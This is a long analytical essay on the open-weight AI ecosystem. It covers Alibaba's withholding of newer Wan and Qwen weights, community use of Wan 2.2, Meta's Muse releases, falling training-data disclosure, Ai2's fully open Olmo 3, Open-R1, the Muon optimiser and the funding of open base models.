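Alibaba still publishes more specialised Wan models. Wan-Dancer turns music into dance videos, and Wan-Animate-2 makes a character copy the movements in another video. Both extend Alibaba's older open models. Wan-AI's *Wan-Dancer-14B* credits Wan 2.1, and the files for Wan-Animate-2 carry the Wan 2.2 name. Both models are of limited use on home computers. *Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default settings need eight of Nvidia's A800 data-centre chips and the smallest set-up tested needs two. Alibaba sells the general Wan video generator and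 gives away tools for narrower jobs, whereas with Qwen it usually keeps the largest model closed and opens smaller ones.

### What Wan's users did next

Many users stayed with Wan 2.2. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, lists download counts for four Wan 2.2 models over 30 days in July 2026, totaling about 479,000. The most popular, a 5-billion-parameter model that runs on a gaming graphics card, had 166,000. Atlas Cloud reported 208,000 downloads for the same model in August. It called this an all-time total, but the figure is probably monthly, because Hugging Face normally displays monthly downloads. If so, interest in Wan 2.2 was growing when Alibaba launched Wan 3.0 without weights.

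Judging by downloads, Wan 2.2 has held people's interest far longer than the 50 days or so that discussion of a new model usually lasts. Downloads and discussion are different measures, though, and automated programs probably made some of the downloads. Interest has probably lasted partly because Alibaba never released an open successor.

Outside developers had also built a lot around the model. Wan-AI's *Wan2.2-Animate-14B* (2025) lists some of the projects:

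- DiffSynth-Studio trains adapters and moves parts of the model in and out of graphics memory, so that it runs on smaller cards.
- WanVideoWrapper, by a developer known as Kijai, brings new research features to ComfyUI before the main program supports them.
- FastVideo includes distilled versions of Wan that generate videos faster.

A ComfyUI collection, *Wan 2.2 ComfyUI Repackaged*, includes models for controlling the action in a clip and adapters that let Wan generate video in fewer steps. Not all of this is independent work, since several of the control models come from alibaba-pai, the account of Alibaba's cloud AI platform. Some of the collection predates Wan 2.5, so it shows how much people built on Wan 2.2 but not how much they added after Alibaba began keeping newer versions closed.

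The evidence that hobbyists kept extending Wan 2.2 is weaker than the evidence that they kept using it. A monthly count of new Wan adapters would settle whether they kept extending it, but nobody appears to have published one, and Lambert and Brand's counts cover only language models.

### Other open models and the paid service

Users who wanted something newer could move to another open model. The Israeli company Lightricks released LTX-2 with its weights and training code, according to GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model*. That was more than Alibaba had published for Wan, and LTX-2 also produced sound. But within three months, at least one user complained to Lightricks that the model was hard to fine-tune and that interest in it was fading.

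Users had much better alternatives by August 2026. On 3 August the Chinese lab MiniMax released H3, its first video model with open weights. It generates clips of up to 15 seconds with stereo sound and can run on Nvidia's 3060, a modest gaming card, according to Rob and Rolland's *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI* (2026). Lightricks released LTX-2.5 on 11 August. It has 22 billion parameters, generates video and sound together, and came with ready-made ComfyUI workflows, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *LTX-2.5* (2026). Alibaba opened its paid test of Wan 3.0 between these two releases.

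There is only anecdotal evidence that people switched. In late November, Hugging Face engineer David Corvoysier had a few spare days on a powerful Amazon machine and chose LTX-2.5 to generate some videos (Corvoysier, 2026, *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*). This was one person's choice, on a machine very different from a hobbyist's.

The third option is the paid service, which people can use without leaving ComfyUI. When Alibaba launched Wan 2.5, ComfyUI added nodes that send the request to Alibaba's servers and return a finished clip. The hosted model made 10-second videos, twice the previous length, with sound. Two readers asked in reply whether a local version was planned.

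The price of a usable clip depends heavily on how many attempts fail. Atlas Cloud paid $0.75 for a five-second clip from Wan 2.7 at full resolution and considers one usable take in three optimistic. At that rate, each usable clip costs $2.25, and a hobbyist would pay $225 for 100. On a home computer, failed attempts use only time and electricity. A 30-second clip from Wan 3.0 cost 36 yuan (about $5) at the highest resolution, before Alibaba's launch discount.

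For some users, the paid service cannot replace open weights at any price, because they cannot attach their own adapters to a model on Alibaba's servers, use it offline, or generate material that Alibaba forbids. This matters to animators with a house style and to the people 404 Media wrote about.

### Llama lost developers before Meta closed its models

In Lambert and Brand's data, the share of new derivatives based on Llama peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024, a month after Meta released Llama 3.1, and fell to 11 per cent by February 2026. But Meta was still releasing open models for much of that time. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024 and gave developers a free alternative in many sizes. Llama 4 arrived in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, and even the smallest Llama 4 model was too large for most home computers. Better competition and a lack of small models explain much of the decline.

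When Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of new Wan models, by contrast, users had no clearly better open model to move to, which may be why so many stayed with Wan.

Llama's share of use through online services fell much faster. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the tokens processed by open models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by January 2026, though the zero means only that no Llama model was among the ten most popular that month. The contrast with derivatives makes sense because an OpenRouter customer can change models by editing one line of a program, while someone who fine-tunes Llama has scripts, test results and habits that suit it.

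Llama also kept a small following after Meta's releases became rare. It accounted for about 10 per cent of new derivatives, about the same as Google's Gemma and more than any other family except Qwen. Its all-time downloads rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, so almost a third came in those six months. Automated tests probably account for some of these downloads.

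### Meta's partial return

Meta moved to closed models with its new Muse family and then partly changed course. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a permissive licence. It also said it would publish the weights of a stronger model (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*).

In an essay published the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control superintelligence, and said that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). He also defended distillation, arguing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. That position would benefit independent developers who train on the output of stronger models.

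Meta's later releases followed the essay only in part. In September it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). It kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, although Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power applies most strongly to that model. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping it closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

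Muse Glimmer matters more to hobbyists than Muse Spark Open, whose weights would take about 408 GB even at 4-bit precision. But neither is a simple upgrade for Llama users. Adapters made for Llama don't work with Muse because its weights are different, so their makers have to train new ones.

### What survives and what is lost

The community keeps the weights its lab has already released and the right to use them. Alibaba published Wan 2.2 under Apache 2.0, so people can keep modifying it and selling work based on it whatever Alibaba does next. But they cannot rebuild it, since the European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* found no description of the training data.

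Tools that work with many models survive best. ComfyUI supported H3 and LTX-2.5 on the days they came out and can also send work to closed models, so the company behind it can earn money whether or not Alibaba releases the weights of the next Wan. Skills and training examples also carry over. Someone who has collected and labelled 200 clips in one animation style can use them to train an adapter for LTX-2.5.

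Tools and adapters for a single model are more vulnerable. WanVideoWrapper is useful because it handles only Wan, so it is of little use to someone who switches to LTX. Adapters may not even work across models of the same version. Wan-AI advises against using ordinary Wan 2.2 adapters with Wan2.2-Animate because further training changed that model's weights, so the results may be unpredictable.

The community also loses regular improvements from the lab. A May 2026 copy of the Wan 2.2 documentation, indexed by Ecosyste.ms (2026), lists no news after 13 November 2025. Volunteers can make Wan 2.2 faster or easier to control, but teaching it to produce 30-second scenes with sound, as Wan 3.0 does, would be much harder.

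When a lab stops releasing open weights, the change can both help and hurt existing adapters for its models. Adapters for Wan 2.2 kept their lead for longer because Alibaba stopped releasing free replacements for the model. However, they probably lost users as some moved to hosted versions or other open models. An adapter made in August 2025 for a personal project could have stayed useful for a year or more, but one published to build its maker's reputation had a worse outlook because attention tends to follow new models.

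### Planning for closure

A developer who expects a lab to close its models has reason to build things that work with any model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool made only for Wan saves its maker $100 of work with each new generation she can download. A general tool fits Wan less well and saves $70, but works with whichever open model is best. Over three generations the general tool saves $210. If s is the chance that Alibaba opens each new generation, and it never reopens once it has closed, the Wan-only tool saves on average:

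100 × (1 + s + s²)

If s, the chance that the lab keeps releasing each time, is 0.9, the Wan-only tool's expected total is $271, and it is the better choice. If s is 0.5, the total falls to $175, and the general tool is better. The two are equal when s is about 0.66, so a risk of closure of about one in three each time is enough to justify choosing the general tool.

It is unclear whether hobbyists think this way. On 29 July 2026, *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* warned readers not to ship a product that depended on Wan 3.0 having an Apache licence. But it also predicted that Wan would stay open, and advised them to set aside four to eight data-centre chips for the new model. Eight days later, Alibaba launched Wan 3.0 as a paid service and did not release the weights, so anyone who followed that advice had set aside chips for a model they could not run on them.

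The article's history of Wan leaves out versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 and calls 2.2 the last of the 2.x series. Those three versions had no weights on Hugging Face, so someone who follows Wan mainly through its downloads could easily miss them. Developers may therefore underestimate the risk that a lab will withhold weights, even after it has done so several times.

Companies have more to lose and seem to react more strongly. According to i-SCOOP, Lightricks' founder, Zeev Farbman, has described the danger of depending on other companies' online models as an "API Trap", and this is one reason Lightricks built its own model. After senior researchers left the Qwen team in March 2026, Farbman said he would speed up his open-weight plans, Digital Today reported. He has a commercial interest in making closed models sound risky, but Lightricks did spend the money to train a model and publish it.

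A hobbyist who moves from Wan to LTX still depends on one company's decisions. According to Atlas Cloud, LTX-2.5 is free only for organisations with less than $10 million in annual revenue, while Wan 2.2 has no such limit. Lightricks could also close its next version, as Alibaba did, and its users would again have only the last weights they had downloaded.

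## Are free weights enough to sustain community innovation?

Free weights are enough to keep independent developers adapting models and writing tools, which is most of what they do. They help much less with finding out why a model behaves as it does, and they don't cover the cost of training the next base model. A few projects that also publish their training data do much of that work and depend on a small number of funders.

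### Borrowing first, building later

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that open models have become reusable parts of larger systems, and that Qwen matters because people keep putting it to new uses. Hugging Face hosts these models, so it gains from reuse, but it does have evidence that companies that use other labs' models can go on to build their own. Tencent put R1 into its consumer products soon after DeepSeek released it, then from May 2025 published more of its own vision, video and 3D models. The social network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili, the delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi had all concentrated on applications, but began training their own models once strong reasoning models were cheap to get.

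All five are large companies with their own data and steady revenue. Arcee also moved from adapting models to pretraining them, but it needed investors' money, and Prime Intellect moved from pretraining to adapting. The companies' record shows that free weights needn't end base-model building, but not that a hobbyist or a non-profit can do the same.

The opposing argument is that a community that only adapts models gets no practice in assembling a pretraining corpus or keeping a long training run going. After some years, few members know how to do either, the public corpora are out of date, and funders see little reason to pay for something Alibaba gives away. The community can then build only on what a lab chooses to release, as Wan's users found when Alibaba did not release the weights of a later version.

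Dependence also has drawbacks while the releases continue. The non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that a lab's design decisions become defaults for everyone who builds on its models. If a lab's tokenizer splits Polish words into many more pieces than English ones, for example, every Polish fine-tune of that model will cost more to run, and fine-tuning alone won't fix it.

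### Tracing a skill to the training data

A team at Georgia Tech wanted to know where a language model's social reasoning comes from, meaning its ability to work out what people believe, feel and intend. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model, because they could read the text it had learned from. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes the work, which went roughly like this:

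1. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, holds about 1.26 billion documents. The team sampled 5.68 million of them from 576 categories, which sort documents by topic and format.
2. They estimated how much each sampled document had influenced the model's answers on a test.
3. They combined the estimates for each category, because, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, scores for single documents are too noisy to use.
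4. They did this for four tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and the other two were the social-science and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU.

The second step relies on the fact that training on a document pushes the weights in a particular direction. In its simplest form the estimate is:

influence ≈ g(question) · g(document)

Here g(document) is the direction in which the document pushes the weights, and g(question) is the direction that would make the right answer more likely. If the two point the same way, the document probably helped. Practical methods add corrections to this product.

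Olmo's answers on SocialIQA drew unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer-support exchanges and question-and-answer threads. Its answers on the other three tests, including the social-science questions, drew more on technical documentation and science writing. When the team made the model "unlearn" the most influential literature documents, its SocialIQA score fell further than when they removed random literature documents.

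This is good evidence for one small model, although the sample covers less than 0.5% of the corpus, and unlearning a document is not the same as never having trained on it. Nobody outside Alibaba could do the same study on Qwen. An outsider could score public documents against Qwen's weights, but a high score for a document would not show that Qwen had trained on that document.

A developer who wants to repair a model has the same problem. If a model is bad at reading customer complaints, results like these suggest which kinds of text it may have lacked. A developer using Olmo can go back to an earlier checkpoint, add more of that text and continue training from there, but one using Qwen can only add it after Alibaba's training is finished. Sometimes even the base model is unavailable, as with Qwen3-32B, whose base version Alibaba never released.

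### Test questions in the training data

Undisclosed training data can also spoil experiments that seem to need only the weights. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5, which many researchers had used to study reinforcement learning, by cutting off the ends of questions from standard mathematics tests and asking the model to continue. Given the first 60 per cent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest of more than half the problems in the widely used MATH-500 set. Given 80 per cent, it answered 63.8 per cent of the problems correctly.

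This is probably because the questions were in the model's training data. If so, when a researcher trains the model further and its score rises, the gain may come from memorized answers. Ai2 points out that this can make a meaningless reward look as effective as a correct one. For such experiments, its Olmo 3 release includes a set of practice problems from which Ai2 removed any that overlapped with the earlier training data.

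Scores from other models raise the same doubt but don't settle it. In Ai2's tests, Qwen3-32B scored 80.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 70.9 on the 2025 one, while Olmo 3.1's score fell only from 80.6 to 78.1. Qwen may have been trained on the 2024 questions. But the score of K2-V2, a fully open model from LLM360, also fell, by eight points, so the 2025 competition may just have been harder. Only Alibaba can search Qwen's training data for the questions, whereas Olmo's is open to anyone.

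Outsiders caught the contamination in Qwen2.5 using only its weights. Open weights therefore allow some auditing, which is much harder with an API-only model that its owner can change at any time. However, a researcher who has only the weights can suspect contamination but can't measure or remove it.

### Disclosure fell more than licences tightened

Longpre and colleagues measured how common this situation has become. They had people check the documentation of 2,875 popular models and weighted the results by downloads, so the figures describe what people download rather than what developers publish.

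| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Training data disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| No licence documented | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded more models with undisclosed training data than models with available training data. Longpre and colleagues first described this as open-weight models overtaking "truly open source" ones. In a revised version of their paper, they claim only that the models with undisclosed data failed the Open Source Initiative's requirement for documenting training data. The revised wording is better, because a model can meet the data requirement and still fall short on its code or licence.

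About two-thirds of the fall came before 2025, and more than half of it between the first two columns, so Chinese labs, whose releases rarely include training data, probably don't explain most of it. Most early downloads were of small models that classify text or turn it into numbers, such as Google's BERT, and their makers commonly used well-known public datasets to train them. People then moved to image generators and chat models, whose makers disclose less. DeepSeek and Qwen had 14 per cent of recent downloads, so they could explain much of the last drop, though this is a guess based on two totals.

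Longpre and colleagues write that licences permitting open use are in steep decline, but in their own table these licences account for 54.1 per cent of downloads in 2023 and 55.1 per cent in 2025. Licences that require attribution grew from almost nothing to 3 per cent, and models that make users accept conditions before downloading also grew. The data end in August 2025, before the revenue limits in the Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max licences. Up to then, developers had kept most of their legal freedom to modify popular models but had less and less information about how those models were made.

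### What Ai2 publishes with Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It aimed to publish the "model flow", its term for everything between the raw text and the finished model. This includes the 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, the larger pool that Ai2 selected them from, the later training sets, the code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 also made a 150-billion-token sample for people who lack the resources to work with the whole corpus.

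The result was close to Alibaba's model of the same size, as Ai2's own tests show. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

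Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3, which makes the result more impressive. But Qwen3 was already seven months old when Olmo 3 came out, and Alibaba has since released several newer generations.

Training Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, from the start of pretraining to the first finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

1,024 chips × 24 hours × 56 days × $2 an hour ≈ $2.75 million

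That is a little less computing than Arcee used to pretrain Trinity Large, and it excludes the earlier experiments, which usually cost more. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work makes up 82 per cent of a training effort in some cases. If that held for Olmo 3, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million in computing. Ai2 uses the estimate to argue for openness, since other teams can reuse published experiments and avoid repeating the ones that failed. A lab that releases only weights shares the finished model but not those experiments.

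### Who pays for Olmo, and who uses it

Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation. It was set up on the instructions of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who also started Ai2. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are providing another $152 million over five years, about half each, for open models that serve science. The first large computing cluster from that award came online in May 2026.

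Despite its funding, the project lost staff to companies it competes with. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether this was the best use of donations. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former staff, including the core of the Olmo team, had joined Microsoft. Meanwhile, the foundation had stopped giving Ai2 an overall annual budget and begun funding individual proposals.

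So a fully open project also depends on decisions made elsewhere, in Ai2's case by a foundation, a government agency, a chipmaker and rival employers. But if Ai2 closed, another team could use its data and code to train the next Olmo, provided someone supplied the chips, whereas Wan's users can't rebuild the weights they have.

Few people use Olmo as an everyday model. When Farhadi left, Ai2 counted 33 million downloads across more than 300 models and other releases. At about the same time, Qwen alone had 942 million. Those who do use Olmo include Nextcloud, which makes collaboration software that organisations run on their own servers. It chose Olmo 3 for its AI features and gave the model its highest ethical rating, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*.

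Olmo's main users are researchers who study language models, while scientists who need a model as a tool are much more likely to pick Qwen. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, who worked on Olmo until mid-2026, writes in *Farewell Ai2* that he met many graduate students building on Olmo when he visited a leading university. He considers research infrastructure to be Ai2's best work. According to Ai2 (2026), researchers at the University of Southern Denmark rebuilt one of Ai2's modular designs, replacing most of the full-size parts with small adapters so that a Danish-language model could run on consumer hardware.

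Ai2 was still publishing heavily at the end of 2026, and several of its newest models are small. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November, presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. They come with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can see when a skill appears during training, or resume training from any checkpoint with different data. The largest model performs about as well as SmolLM3, a popular 3-billion-parameter model, after training on less than half as much text. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published a day later, presents a 4-billion-parameter model that does research on the web.

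Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which would cost $576 at the hypothetical $3 per chip-hour used for the earlier training runs. The largest takes a week on 16 such servers, or about $64,500 at the same price. Hobbyists can therefore afford to practise pretraining a modern design at the smallest sizes. Olmicro also comes in the small sizes that Alibaba has neglected since March. But these are base models, so someone who wants an assistant on a laptop would have to post-train one first.

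### R1, Tülu and Open-R1

Chinese labs publish papers that explain their methods as well as releasing weights. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 described how to train a model to reason by rewarding it for correct answers that a program can check. DeepSeek did not release the training data or training code, and within days Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to recreate them.

Open-R1 planned to copy DeepSeek's small models by training on R1's worked answers, then repeat the reinforcement learning, and finally go all the way from a base model to a reasoning model. By May 2025 the project had finished the first step, publishing 350,000 checked examples and a 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned about as well as DeepSeek's own model of that size. This falls short of reproducing R1, since the examples came from R1 itself.

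Others repeated the reinforcement learning on a tiny scale. TinyZero, by researchers at Berkeley, taught a 3-billion-parameter model to solve a number puzzle for less than $30 of computing, and the model began checking its own attempts, as DeepSeek had described. TinyZero and Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter model both started from Qwen weights. This strongly supports the optimists, because free weights and a published method let people with very little money test a leading lab's claim within weeks.

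The method had also appeared outside China. In autumn 2024 Ai2 published Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that it applied to Meta's free Llama 3 weights, and the paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this kind of training. There is no sign that DeepSeek took the idea from Ai2. The two probably reached it separately, but DeepSeek had the chips and people to take it further. Lambert admits that Ai2 was then too slow to react to reasoning models, although it had been doing similar work. He thinks that fully open post-training recipes are now about as far behind the labs as they have ever been.

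### Muon

Muon, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) that Arcee used for Trinity, is the clearest case of an idea moving from a small project to a Chinese lab. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest Keller Jordan started in 2024 to train a small language model on public web text to a fixed error level as fast as possible. Contestants all use eight H100 chips and publish the code and logs of each record.

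The starting recipe took 45 minutes to run, and by early 2025 contestants had cut that to under three. At $3 per chip-hour, the cost of a run fell from $18 to about $1.20, so someone with a new idea could test it many times in an evening.

Muon updates the tables of weights inside a model. Suppose that an ordinary update would change a table by 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in another. The model would learn very slowly from the second direction. Muon rescales the update so that both changes are about 1. Calculating this exactly at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications.

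Nobody knew whether this would help with a large model, and the contestants couldn't afford to find out. Moonshot AI tested it in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, published in February 2025. The company added weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the update for each table. It found that Muon then needed about half as much computing as AdamW, the usual optimiser, to get the same result. It trained a 16-billion-parameter model with Muon, published the code and the model, and later used a version of Muon for Kimi K2.

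Muon supports the argument about dependence because it improves pretraining, which a person who only fine-tunes Qwen has little reason to think about. It came from people who were training models from scratch on open data, with no hope of producing a useful model. The speedrun contest also shows that pretraining skill takes few resources to maintain. A stronger Qwen doesn't make the contest less interesting, since the contestants only want to beat the previous time.

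People who acquire such skills are harder to keep. Jordan joined OpenAI soon after publishing Muon, and the Olmo team went to Microsoft. These moves are good for them and probably one reason others join in, but the community has to keep training newcomers.

### Paying for the next open base model

Lambert launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, in August 2025. Its argument is that whoever makes the best open models shapes what researchers everywhere study and build on, that Chinese labs had taken that position, and that the United States should fund a serious competitor. It called for at least one American lab devoted to open models with 10,000 or more leading chips. At the $2 an hour that Ai2 uses in its own accounts, renting that many chips for a year would cost:

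10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $175 million

Ai2's $152 million award comes to about $30 million a year. The ATOM lab would need almost six times that for chips alone, which is not a large sum for a government. The House committee chairs who warned about Chinese models in November also want more open American models.

OpenAI, Nvidia, Arcee and Meta have all released open-weight models since the campaign began, which weakens the case for subsidising another set of weights. But gpt-oss, for example, came without its training data, so it is no better than Qwen for a study like Georgia Tech's. Another objection to a subsidy is that companies would hire away a publicly funded lab's staff, as Microsoft did with Ai2's, and $175 million of chips would not prevent that. The public would still have data and recipes if the lab published everything, but much less if the lab published only weights.

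The proposal also matters less to independent developers than its authors hope. A hobbyist in Warsaw who moved from Qwen to an American model would be replacing one distant supplier with another, as in a move from Wan to LTX. Developers are better served by several suppliers that are unlikely to all stop releasing weights for the same reason. Public projects in other countries add to the number of suppliers. Switzerland's Apertus, for instance, is fully open, though its 70-billion-parameter model scored far below Olmo 3 in Ai2's tests.

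The Open Source Initiative wants more than free weights. Its definition of open-source AI requires weights, code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something equivalent. Free-software advocates objected in 2024 that this can let a developer describe the data without releasing it, while Meta objected that no single definition could fit AI. Labs also have practical reasons not to release their training data. DeepSeek, for example, presumably has no right to give away data it licensed from third parties.

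Training data can be useful even to developers who can't afford to retrain a model on it, which the pragmatists on r/LocalLLaMA would say is nearly all of them. The Georgia Tech team didn't retrain a model and needed only a sample of the documents and a 7-billion-parameter model. Developers who never open the corpus can also benefit from what others find in it.

A label would not settle who pays, though. The Open Source Initiative cites a Mozilla report that puts open models at 20 per cent of AI use, measured in tokens, and 4 per cent of revenue. By that count an open model earns about a sixth as much per token as a closed one:

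(4 ÷ 20) ÷ (96 ÷ 80) = 1/6

Many people use open models because they are cheap, but the low price leaves developers with little money to build the next one. Alibaba can cover the shortfall with revenue from its cloud business, and Moonshot is trying to cover it by charging companies that host its models. Ai2 gives away more than either but has no comparable source of revenue, so it has to seek new funding from a foundation and a government every few years.
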